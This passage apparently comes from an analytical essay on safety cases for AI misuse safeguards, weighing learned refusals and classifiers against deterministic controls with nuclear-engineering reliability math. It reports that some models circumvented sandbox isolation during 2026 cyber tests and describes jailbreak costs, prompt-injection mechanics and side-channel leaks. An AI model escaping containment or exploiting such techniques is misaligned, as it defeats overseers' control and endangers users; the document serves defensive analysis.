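Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives an estimate of how often such gaps will be open. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's name for a set of stricter protections to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. In the example, an attacker gets 5 answers on a day when a jailbreak is available and about 1.4 on any other day. If a jailbreak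 is available on one day in ten, the project takes 56 days instead of 70, and if it is available on one day in five, the project takes 47.

That calculation relies on the sixth assumption. An attacker who could save up 100 questions and ask them all on a single open day would probably have to wait only a week or two for one. Anthropic thinks novices need advice throughout a project that lasts weeks or months, but it acknowledges that some might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without further help.

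### Delay in physical security

Security engineers have long counted delay as protection, under strict conditions. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has withstood testers with tools for 30 minutes of working time. Its maker does not claim that burglars could never open it, but the half hour is valuable if an alarm goes off and somebody comes.

At a nuclear site, designers treat an intruder's path as a series of barriers, each with a delay, and count only the delay that remains after an alarm. Suppose a fence takes 1 minute to get through, a wall takes 4 and a vault door takes 10, and guards arrive 8 minutes after an alarm. A sensor on the fence or the wall gives them enough time. If the only sensor is inside the vault, they arrive too late, even though the barriers are just as strong. The critical detection point is the last point at which an alarm leaves the guards enough time, and sensors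 beyond it are not counted. If the fence sensor detects 50% of intruders and the wall sensor independently detects 80%, the guards have a 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% chance of stopping the intruder, provided they always respond in time.

An AI developer has rough equivalents. Classifier flags and reports from outside testers serve as detection, the work of finding a jailbreak as delay, and bans, patches and restricted access as the response. Clymer and colleagues compare three months with one month to check whether the response comes in time.

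The designers of a nuclear site usually plan for intruders who will not give up, so they give no credit for delay without detection. Clymer and colleagues do give such credit, because some novices will lose patience even if nobody notices them. This is reasonable if the attacker works alone with a small budget, but a foreign intelligence service could pay staff to continue for a year.

The alarm is also less dependable in an AI system, because one classifier may serve as both the barrier and the sensor. A jailbreak that the classifier does not recognise gets through unflagged. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem with more powerful classifiers that run offline, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors who monitor public forums and black markets.

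### The structure of the argument

Clymer and colleagues arrange all this as a tree of claims, in which the indented claims support the one above them:

- The assistant does not raise the risk from a certain class of harm above the threshold.
  - The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, help along that pathway keeps the risk below the threshold.
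    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month.
    - The evaluations do not understate the risk one month ahead.
      - The main red-team test is conservative. Its requests resemble those of real attackers, its safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, its testers are more capable than novices, and the model behaves the same way in the test as in use.
      - The estimated time cost of bans is conservative.
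      - The uplift model does not understate the current risk.
      - The simulation does not understate how fast risk would grow if the safeguards suddenly failed.
    - The estimated risk one month ahead is below the threshold.
  - The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is in use.

The red team's curves are measurements, but much of the other evidence in the tree is expert assessment. Experts judge whether the requests are representative, whether there is only one dangerous pathway, and whether the uplift model's parameters and assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against compensating by making every estimate extremely cautious, since the evaluations might then "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

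The tree is still easier to update than a single refusal rate. If a new jailbreak appears on a public forum, the developer can put the new evasion time into the tree and see whether the estimated risk remains acceptable. A refusal rate measured on old attacks would stay the same until somebody repeated the test with new ones.

### What testers have measured

In one of the largest reported tests of this kind, Anthropic invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50.

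These hours are fewer than a typical person would need, because they come only from the people who succeeded and leave out the 335 who spent time without finishing. A grader also told the testers whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

The example's half day per request is also close to one of these measurements. Even after answering seven questions, the four successful testers each needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth. At three hours a request, 100 requests would take 300 hours, or about 38 eight-hour days. If a single 50-hour search produced a technique that worked on everything afterwards, the search would add only about six working days to the 20-day project. A safety case therefore has to establish whether an attacker has to spend this time on every request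 or only once.

Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. The classifiers in this test were larger than the ones it later deployed and blocked more harmless requests. Getting answers to other questions may be easier, and attackers will probably improve with practice. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours without finding a universal jailbreak that worked across most questions and produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

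A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unprotected model, and a third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks worsen answers as much.

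The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that attacks developers' safeguards to test them, has found jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

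The time needed to find a jailbreak varied widely between models. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

Even seven hours is only about one working day. If a jailbreak kept working for the whole 20-day project, an expert would finish in about 21 days, and almost as many people would persist for 21 days as for 20. UK AISI's experts may also be faster than outside attackers because of the access they have. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that testers could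 examine the others separately.

Protection also varies by topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about UK AISI's work, gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. The invented company could not use the five-hour figure as evidence about attempts to steal customer records, even if its agent ran on the same model.

A more recent comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort in dollars. It describes automated attacks that try many combinations of known jailbreak techniques. The testers count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

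| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the domains tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The novice attacker that Clymer and colleagues describe has up to $30,000, so might be able to afford even $14,000, although that figure is a lower bound. The costs also assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

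These differences make it hard to credit one model's safeguards with reducing total risk. If an equally capable competing model costs $58 to break, an attacker will probably use that model, and the number of successful attacks may hardly fall. A developer could argue that its own assistant adds no risk because a badly protected alternative already exists. Anthropic avoids this argument by measuring added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023.

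Automation makes human hours a less reliable measure. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, nearly fifty times the novice's whole budget. But an attacker may not need to repeat the search. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an expert releases such a tool, a novice can use it without putting in the hours the expert needed to build it.

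### Harms that need only a few requests

Counting the attacker's time works best for projects that need many answers over several weeks. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, because the developer would probably not have time to respond. They leave that problem to future work. Anthropic says its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, although it considers those threats less likely.

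At the invented company, one successful request can leak another customer's record, so an attacker does not have to keep a jailbreak working for weeks. If the refusal and the classifier fail independently on every try, one request in 1,000 gets past both. A program that sends one request a second would get one through in about 17 minutes on average.

Bans could make this much slower. If the company closed an account after ten suspicious requests and a replacement took half a day, 1,000 requests would use up 100 accounts and take about 50 days. Most of the delay would come from the identity checks. An attacker with a large supply of stolen accounts could avoid that delay.

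The company also has to avoid counting the delay twice. If its figure of 1,000 hostile requests a year comes from the logs of a system that already had these safeguards, the figure reflects the people who gave up, and the company cannot lower it again to account for attackers discouraged by refusals. It can still credit the permission check, which, if it has no flaw, blocks repeated attempts as reliably as the first.

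## The case for relying on deterministic controls

An attacker who tries a thousand phrasings on the invented company's agent is looking for one that it won't refuse. The permission check compares the account that the customer logged in to with the account that owns the record, and blocks the lookup if they differ. It doesn't use the wording of the request, so rephrasing can't change the result. Some people therefore want to give a refusal little or no credit wherever a rule like this can block the same action.

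Supporters of deterministic controls can point to evidence that learned safeguards are more likely to fail when attackers can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, when attackers hid instructions in the material that a coding agent was reading. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the success rate would have reached 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so the model resisted repeated attacks better than independence would predict, though attackers with a hundred attempts still usually succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that such a defence reduces the number of incidents without setting a limit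 on it. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds deterministic security tools.

### Agents that read untrusted text

The argument is strongest for agents that read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that text, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds a hidden instruction to approve the CV for interview, and the model approves it.

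Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a web form. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. A model receives its instructions and the stranger's text as one stream and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Training can make the model favour the real instructions, but it cannot create a boundary between them and the stranger's text.

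The NCSC post therefore recommends designing systems on the assumption that attackers can always confuse the model. Its main advice is to put deterministic safeguards around the model's actions. It also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the invented company's agent could open only customer A's records while reading an email from customer A. A prompt injection in the email would then gain the sender nothing they could not already get. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

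### Separating instructions from data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) turns this into a design principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this, each of which still leaves the attacker some influence.

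| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the model to pick a different action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something as simple as yes or no | Get a document wrongly marked, for example as an invoice |
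| Dual model | A privileged model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs on the untrusted text | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence which action the model takes, but not how it words the answer |

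In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich combined several of these ideas in a system called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Suppose the invented company's agent also answers email. An attacker writes in about an order and adds a hidden instruction to send another customer's record. With CaMeL, the agent would handle the email like this:

1. The company's own instruction goes to the privileged model: find the order that this email is about and reply with its record. This model never sees the email.
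2. The privileged model writes a short program. It reads the email, extracts an order number, looks up the record and sends it to the person who wrote in.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the order number, it passes the email to the quarantined model.
4. The hidden instruction fools the quarantined model, which returns the other customer's order number. The interpreter stores this number with a tag showing where it came from.
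5. The interpreter looks up the record and tags it with the people allowed to read it.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that compares the tags with the recipient. The attacker is not on the list, so the record stays where it is.

Steps 1 to 3 keep the attacker from adding an action to the plan. But the attacker could still cause a leak by changing one number in the existing plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with checks on a plan before it runs, also makes the point that isolation alone does not protect the data that goes into a correctly chosen action. The tags and the policy in steps 4 to 6 protect that data, so the worst this attacker can do is cause a useless reply, even though the quarantined model was completely fooled.

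The guarantee depends on correct tags. If the company identifies customers by the sender's address and an attacker can forge one, the interpreter will send the record to the wrong person. Narisetty and colleagues think tagging is where real deployments will fail, and they found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to assign tags. One of those systems treats untagged data as trusted, so a forgotten tag creates a vulnerability.

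### What the protection costs

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 office-style tasks and 629 attacks on agents performing them. The figures below include results for Progent, which checks each action against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Progent's developers ran the original test, and Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of it with a small open model.

| System | Successful attacks, without → with the defence | Tasks completed under attack, without → with the defence |
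|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None with the defence, among attacks it was designed to stop | 84% → 77% |
| Progent, original test | 39.9% → 1.0% | – |
| Progent, repeat test | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text as an undefended agent, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in the repeat test.

In Progent, ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model drafts them and can loosen them as the task goes on, so an attacker can target the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They warn that the disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack. The invented company's permission check can't be attacked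 this way because programmers wrote its rule in advance.

AgentDojo also makes defences that hold the agent to a plan look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They built 60 harder tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. These take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo, and each contains at least one third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks because it relied on its initial plan. Progent also did badly, because it is hard to write accurate rules for a large set of tools. Li and colleagues judged none of the nine defences they compared ready for real use.

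*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL that shows the same trade-off more directly. With the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer of its tasks.

Developers can recover some of the lost ability through better preparation. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must first document the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to several agents working together, treats this documentation as a modest one-time job.

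The invented company is well placed to accept the restrictions because looking up an order and sending its record follows the same short plan every time. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed plan, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

### Deterministic analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have a formal way to leave a fallible barrier out of one argument while counting it in another. In deterministic safety analysis, they assume that a particular accident has begun and work out whether the plant stays within fixed physical limits. For a broken cooling pipe, the analysis goes roughly as follows:

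1. The engineers assume that the pipe breaks, however good its maintenance record is.
2. They choose unfavourable starting conditions, such as a reactor running slightly above its licensed power.
3. They assume the worst single additional failure in the safety systems, for example that one emergency pump does not start.
4. They give no credit to helpful equipment that does not meet safety standards, even if it would probably work.
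5. They calculate what happens and compare it with a limit. In the United States, the metal casing of the fuel must generally stay below 1,204 °C.

The plant either passes or fails. Probability affects which accidents the engineers have to consider, but they cannot give a barrier partial credit for working most of the time.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers what deterministic analysis leaves out, such as accidents with several simultaneous failures and the ordinary equipment that would probably help in an accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Since 1995, the US regulator's policy has been to use PRA to complement deterministic analysis, so a good result in one does not make up for a failure in the other.

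The invented company could adopt the same division. For the deterministic analysis, it would assume that an attacker has fully deceived the model and give no credit to the refusal or the classifier. The permission check would then have to stop all 1,000 hostile requests, which it does if it has no flaw. But the worst single failure is a flaw in the permission check, which would leave no credited barrier, so the company would fail the analysis.

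To pass, it needs a second deterministic control that works differently. The mail server could refuse to send a record to any address except the one on file for its owner. If each control has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, there is 1 chance in 10,000 that both are flawed. The average without the learned layers would be:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 breaches a year

This average is five times the company's target of 0.02 breaches a year, although the chance of having no breaches is 99.99%. It is high because the one bad case in 10,000 involves 1,000 breaches a year. Counting the refusal and the classifier at their measured rates lowers the average to 0.0001. The company would pass the deterministic analysis without counting the model's refusal, but would need credit for learned safeguards to meet its numerical target.

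Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to combine the two kinds of analysis in this way. They consider the models too opaque to provide deterministic evidence, so they call for research into provably safe AI systems. Controls outside the model partly avoid this problem, since an engineer can verify the mail server's rule without understanding the model.

### A possibly perfect channel

A company that combines the two kinds of safeguard in a calculation needs a reason to multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) provide one in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They started from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs on about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to claim that it contains no mistakes, so the requirement was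 to show a failure probability no worse than 0.001. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer might plausibly argue it has no design faults.

For two complex channels, multiplying the failure probabilities usually gives too low an answer, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby replace one of the probabilities with a different kind of number. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the share of demands on which A fails, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

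chance that the system fails ≤ chance that A fails and B is imperfect = p_A × p_B

The inequality comes from a pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The multiplication works because whether B contains a flaw does not change from one demand to the next, so an unusually hard demand that defeats A does not make a flaw in B any more likely.

The result holds under several conditions:

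- **B has to be simple.** Someone must be able to make a credible case that it will never fail, with evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and tests without a failure. If the final checks reveal a single fault, the claim is dead and the developer has to replace the whole channel.
- **Perfection refers to safety, and not to the written requirements, which may be wrong.** In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, with plenty of fuel left elsewhere. A separate device was monitoring fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both main fuel computers had failed.
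- **The tests of A have to match real use.** Each kind of demand must turn up in testing exactly as often as it does in operation, and the testers need a sound way to tell success from failure.
- **The channels should share almost nothing.** Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, C, for the chance of a fault common to both, such as a mistaken idea of what the system is for.

With that term, the formula becomes:

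chance that the system fails ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

The capital letters stand for an assessor's best estimates, since nobody knows the true values. Littlewood and Rushby give an example in which C is 0.00001, P_A is 0.001 and P_B is 0.01, and the result is about 0.00002.

An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor might wonder whether the same developers understood B's task. C is meant to account for such links. Littlewood and Rushby also describe another approach, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B can be 85% confident in the product. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later relaxed the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it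 makes no practical difference.

### The invented company's two channels

For the invented company, the refusal and the classifier together form channel A, which fails on 0.001 of attacks if they fail independently. The permission check is channel B, with a 0.01 chance of a flaw. The bound is 0.00001 per request, or 0.01 breaches a year over 1,000 requests. Adding Littlewood and Rushby's value for C doubles this to about 0.02, which is the company's limit. One plausible common fault is a login system that merges the accounts of two customers who share a phone number. Both the model and the permission check would then treat a request for the wrong person's record as legitimate.

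Leaving C aside, the company still has a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of about one a year. The difference between this and a random failure grows with time. The table below covers ten years and 10,000 attacks, assuming nobody finds and fixes a flaw. The first row replaces the permission check with another learned safeguard that independently misses 1% of the attacks reaching it.

| Safeguards | Chance of any breach in ten years | Breaches if there are any |
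|---|---|---|
| Refusal, classifier and a third learned layer | 9.5% | Usually one |
| Refusal, classifier and permission check | 1% | About ten |
| Permission check alone | 1% | About 10,000 |

The first two rows have the same average of 0.1 breaches over the decade, but the company with a permission check is far more likely to have none. If it removed the refusal and the classifier, its chance of having any breach would stay at 1%, but in that 1% of cases it would have a thousand times as many breaches, and the first would come within hours of launch instead of after about a year. Such a company has little reason to credit its refusal if it cares mainly about whether a breach ever happens, but good reason if it also cares about the size of the damage.

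Attackers can weaken two parts of the argument. The tests of channel A are supposed to match real demands, but attackers choose their demands to make the refusal fail. If they learn to beat the refusal and the classifier every time, p_A rises to 1 and only the 0.01 remains. Multiplying the two probabilities may also be invalid. Once people learn that the permission check has a flaw, they have more reason to work on the refusal in front of it, so a flaw in B would make failures of A more likely. The pessimistic assumption about B, however, already covers an attacker who knows exactly how to exploit its flaw.

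The company also needs to justify its figure of 0.01. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for extensively verified software. A permission check that one programmer wrote in an afternoon does not warrant a number in that range, even if it is very short.

### Harm that no permission check can see

A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without opening a file or sending money. It only has to write an answer, which is its intended function, so software that checks permissions cannot distinguish the explanation from a chemistry lesson. Narisetty and colleagues list this kind of harm among the limits of every system they compared, and CaMeL's designers explicitly left it out of their aims. The same gap appears in ordinary office work when a poisoned document causes a misleading summary and a person acts on it.

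Supporters of deterministic controls can only partly answer this objection. A system can restrict who may use a model, and where an answer has a fixed form, such as a number or a yes or no, ordinary code can reject everything else. Neither control helps with free text from a model that anyone may use. For dangerous knowledge, then, deterministic controls usually can't replace a refusal, and a safety argument has to rely on learned safeguards or on keeping the model from the public.

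Deterministic controls can only partly prevent other harms, such as those that arise when untrusted text is supposed to cause an action. For example, a user might tell an assistant to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an extreme case from AgentDojo, in which the task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks off, its planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, so the attack succeeded. The paper treats such tasks as a limit on this whole family of defences because several independent systems failed on the same ones.

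The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action. This works if the user reads each request carefully, but people who see dozens of requests a day start clicking through them. User approval is then another fallible barrier and needs a failure probability like any other.

Information can also escape without any forbidden action. An attacker might make a program stop with an error only if a private fact is true, then learn whether it is true by watching for the remaining steps. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system. Such a leak usually reveals much less than a whole record, so it matters more for a password or a medical diagnosis than for an order history.

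### When sandboxes fail

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems that they should not have been able to access. Both companies had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the models' full abilities. Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access in one group of incidents to a test environment that a third party had misconfigured, which left the internet reachable. The company says it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense". OpenAI's models, by contrast, circumvented controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

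In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the companies had set p_A close to 1, which left only the chance that the sandbox had a flaw, and it did have one. Opponents of relying on deterministic controls can fairly say that supporters compare the measured failures of refusals with a sandbox that is perfect only in theory.

Supporters can answer that a sandbox is a poor candidate for perfection. It depends on a lot of software and on settings that people change between tests, whereas a permission check can be a few lines long. A capable model can also search a sandbox for weaknesses, much as an attacker looks for ways around a refusal. The argument for a possibly perfect channel therefore applies far better to the invented company's rule about account numbers than to a sandbox containing a model with hacking skills.

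After their deterministic controls proved fallible, both companies strengthened them and added learned safeguards, which are also fallible. OpenAI redesigned its network so that compromising one component does not by itself give access to the internet, which resembles the nuclear engineers' rule about single failures. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier that blocks a model's action when the model appears to be trying to escape.

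Anthropic now expects its partners to verify a sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. When it reviewed its own recent tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Such flaws don't fit the assumption that a control's imperfections stay the same over time, because a control that was sound one day may have a gap the next. If the invented company changed its permission settings every month, and each change had a 1% chance of opening a gap, the chance of at least one gap during the year would be about 11%.

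## Company frameworks and the case for judging without a number

When OpenAI approved Astra for release in September 2026, it published the model's 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreak tests, but no estimate of the remaining risk and no minimum refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 59% refusal rate, was already on the market. Other developers of advanced AI also measure their safeguards, often in detail, and then have a group of people judge whether the results are good enough for release.

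Companies publish their rules for these decisions in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose frameworks had capability thresholds in 2025. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards. The nine companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR also noted that xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

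### Anthropic's argument against a numeric target

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy did not define the level of robustness required, so Anthropic had to decide what would be robust enough when it activated the safeguards that May, and it chose not to set a number.

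Anthropic's main reason was a lack of evidence. Nobody has yet shown from experience how likely AI is to help someone build and use such a weapon. It wrote that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It also did not think anyone could confidently estimate the expected damage.

Anthropic therefore adopted a "largely qualitative interpretation" of its own rule. It would identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in those paths. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. It would meet the standard by making such jailbreaks much harder to develop or obtain. Outsiders can at least partly check whether it has done so.

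Anthropic acknowledged that people could read the policy more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm, however unlikely, or safeguards that stop every attack along the likely ones. It rejected both readings. The policy called for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be unnecessary if the defences were never supposed to fail. Anthropic also argued that the burden of extremely restrictive measures could outweigh their benefits and that such measures could take effort away from other work on reducing risk.

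The argument about statistics has some force, and the invented company can show why. It wants no more than 0.02 breaches a year and has a 1% chance of a flaw in its permission check. The failure rate it can accept for the refusal and the classifier together is:

acceptable failure rate = 0.02 ÷ (hostile requests a year × 0.01)

| Hostile requests a year | Acceptable failure rate for the two learned layers |
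|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 |

The company cannot work out a target without some idea of how many hostile requests to expect. People try to steal customer records all the time, so the company will soon have logs to help it estimate the number of those requests. Logs will help less with biological weapons, because attempts to build them are rare and the people who make them try to hide it.

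But this argument applies to the number of attackers and the damage they might do, and much less to the failure rate of the safeguards, on which Anthropic had plenty of data. Its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that disguised harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques. They blocked 98.3% of a set of jailbreaks from an earlier bug bounty, in which outside testers could earn rewards for successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous system. They also blocked all the prompts from an internal trial about planning an attack. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions, but Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on these because they leave out the most dangerous questions.

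None of these figures was a pass mark, so a reader of the report cannot tell whether Anthropic would still have gone ahead if the new classifiers had blocked 95% of the earlier jailbreaks instead of 98.3%.

### The number behind a judgement

Critics can reply that a decision to release a model assumes a number even if nobody states it. Suppose the invented company's managers are impressed by the test results for the refusal and the classifier, and approve the release without calculating how often attacks would get past both. The agent will still meet its target only if that fraction is no more than 0.002. If the managers privately think it is about 0.01, they are accepting about 0.1 breaches a year, five times their target. Writing down 0.002 would give other people a specific figure to dispute, though it would not make the figure correct.

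In its 2025 policy, Anthropic came close to conceding this point. The policy called for the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within "the accepted risk range", which assumes that such a range exists. Anthropic also said that it would consider costly countermeasures if effective public jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than its estimate of one day in every five to ten, or less often. This implies that Anthropic would no longer have considered its safeguards sufficient at some frequency above one day in five, but it did not specify that frequency.

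For an attacker who depends on public jailbreaks, one day in ten is roughly equivalent to a failure probability of 0.1 for all the learned safeguards together. That happens to be the most credit ONR's inspectors would normally allow for a group of low-integrity computer systems. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the failures from a public jailbreak all happen on the same days. Still, although the company declined to set a number, an engineer could use its estimate in a risk calculation.

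Verbal judgements are also hard to add up, because two people could agree with every one of them and still disagree widely about the total risk. Anthropic listed six other ways in which someone might get sustained help with a weapon, such as finding a private jailbreak, buying one on the black market, misusing a trusted customer's access or stealing the model. It considered each unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 1% chance a year, and the six are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 6%. If it means 5%, the chance is about 26%.

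People who prefer to judge without a number can point out that targets also cause problems. Once a company has a pass mark, its engineers can train a model on questions like those in the test until it passes, and the score is then weaker evidence of how the model handles other questions. Managers may also ignore evidence that does not change the score, such as a new jailbreak that nobody has added to the test. A group that considers all the evidence can respond to that jailbreak immediately.

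Such a group still needs some idea of how much protection is enough, and a comparison with an older model does not provide one. In its safety overview for the release, OpenAI described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the cybersecurity tests, the share of requests the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. But Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of hacking ability. If each successful attack could do five times as much damage as before, the total risk would be about the same despite the better refusals.

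### How Anthropic credits its safeguards

Anthropic gave trained refusals very little credit in its 2025 report, writing that many widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models at the time. Its argument depended instead on the classifiers and on its ability to notice and fix failures. Refusal training was already part of the company's lower safety standard, and it was just one of several layers under the stricter one.

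The stricter standard had seven criteria:

- **Threat modelling.** Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an attacker could misuse the system to cause a catastrophe.
- **Layered defences.** Each layer should catch attempts that got past the one before.
- **Red-teaming.** Tests had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.
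- **Rapid repair.** Anthropic had to find and fix jailbreaks before they added much to the risk.
- **Monitoring.** It had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable.
- **Trusted users.** Customers who received a model with fewer safeguards needed other controls that gave equivalent assurance.
- **Other companies' platforms.** The same criteria applied when a partner hosted the model.

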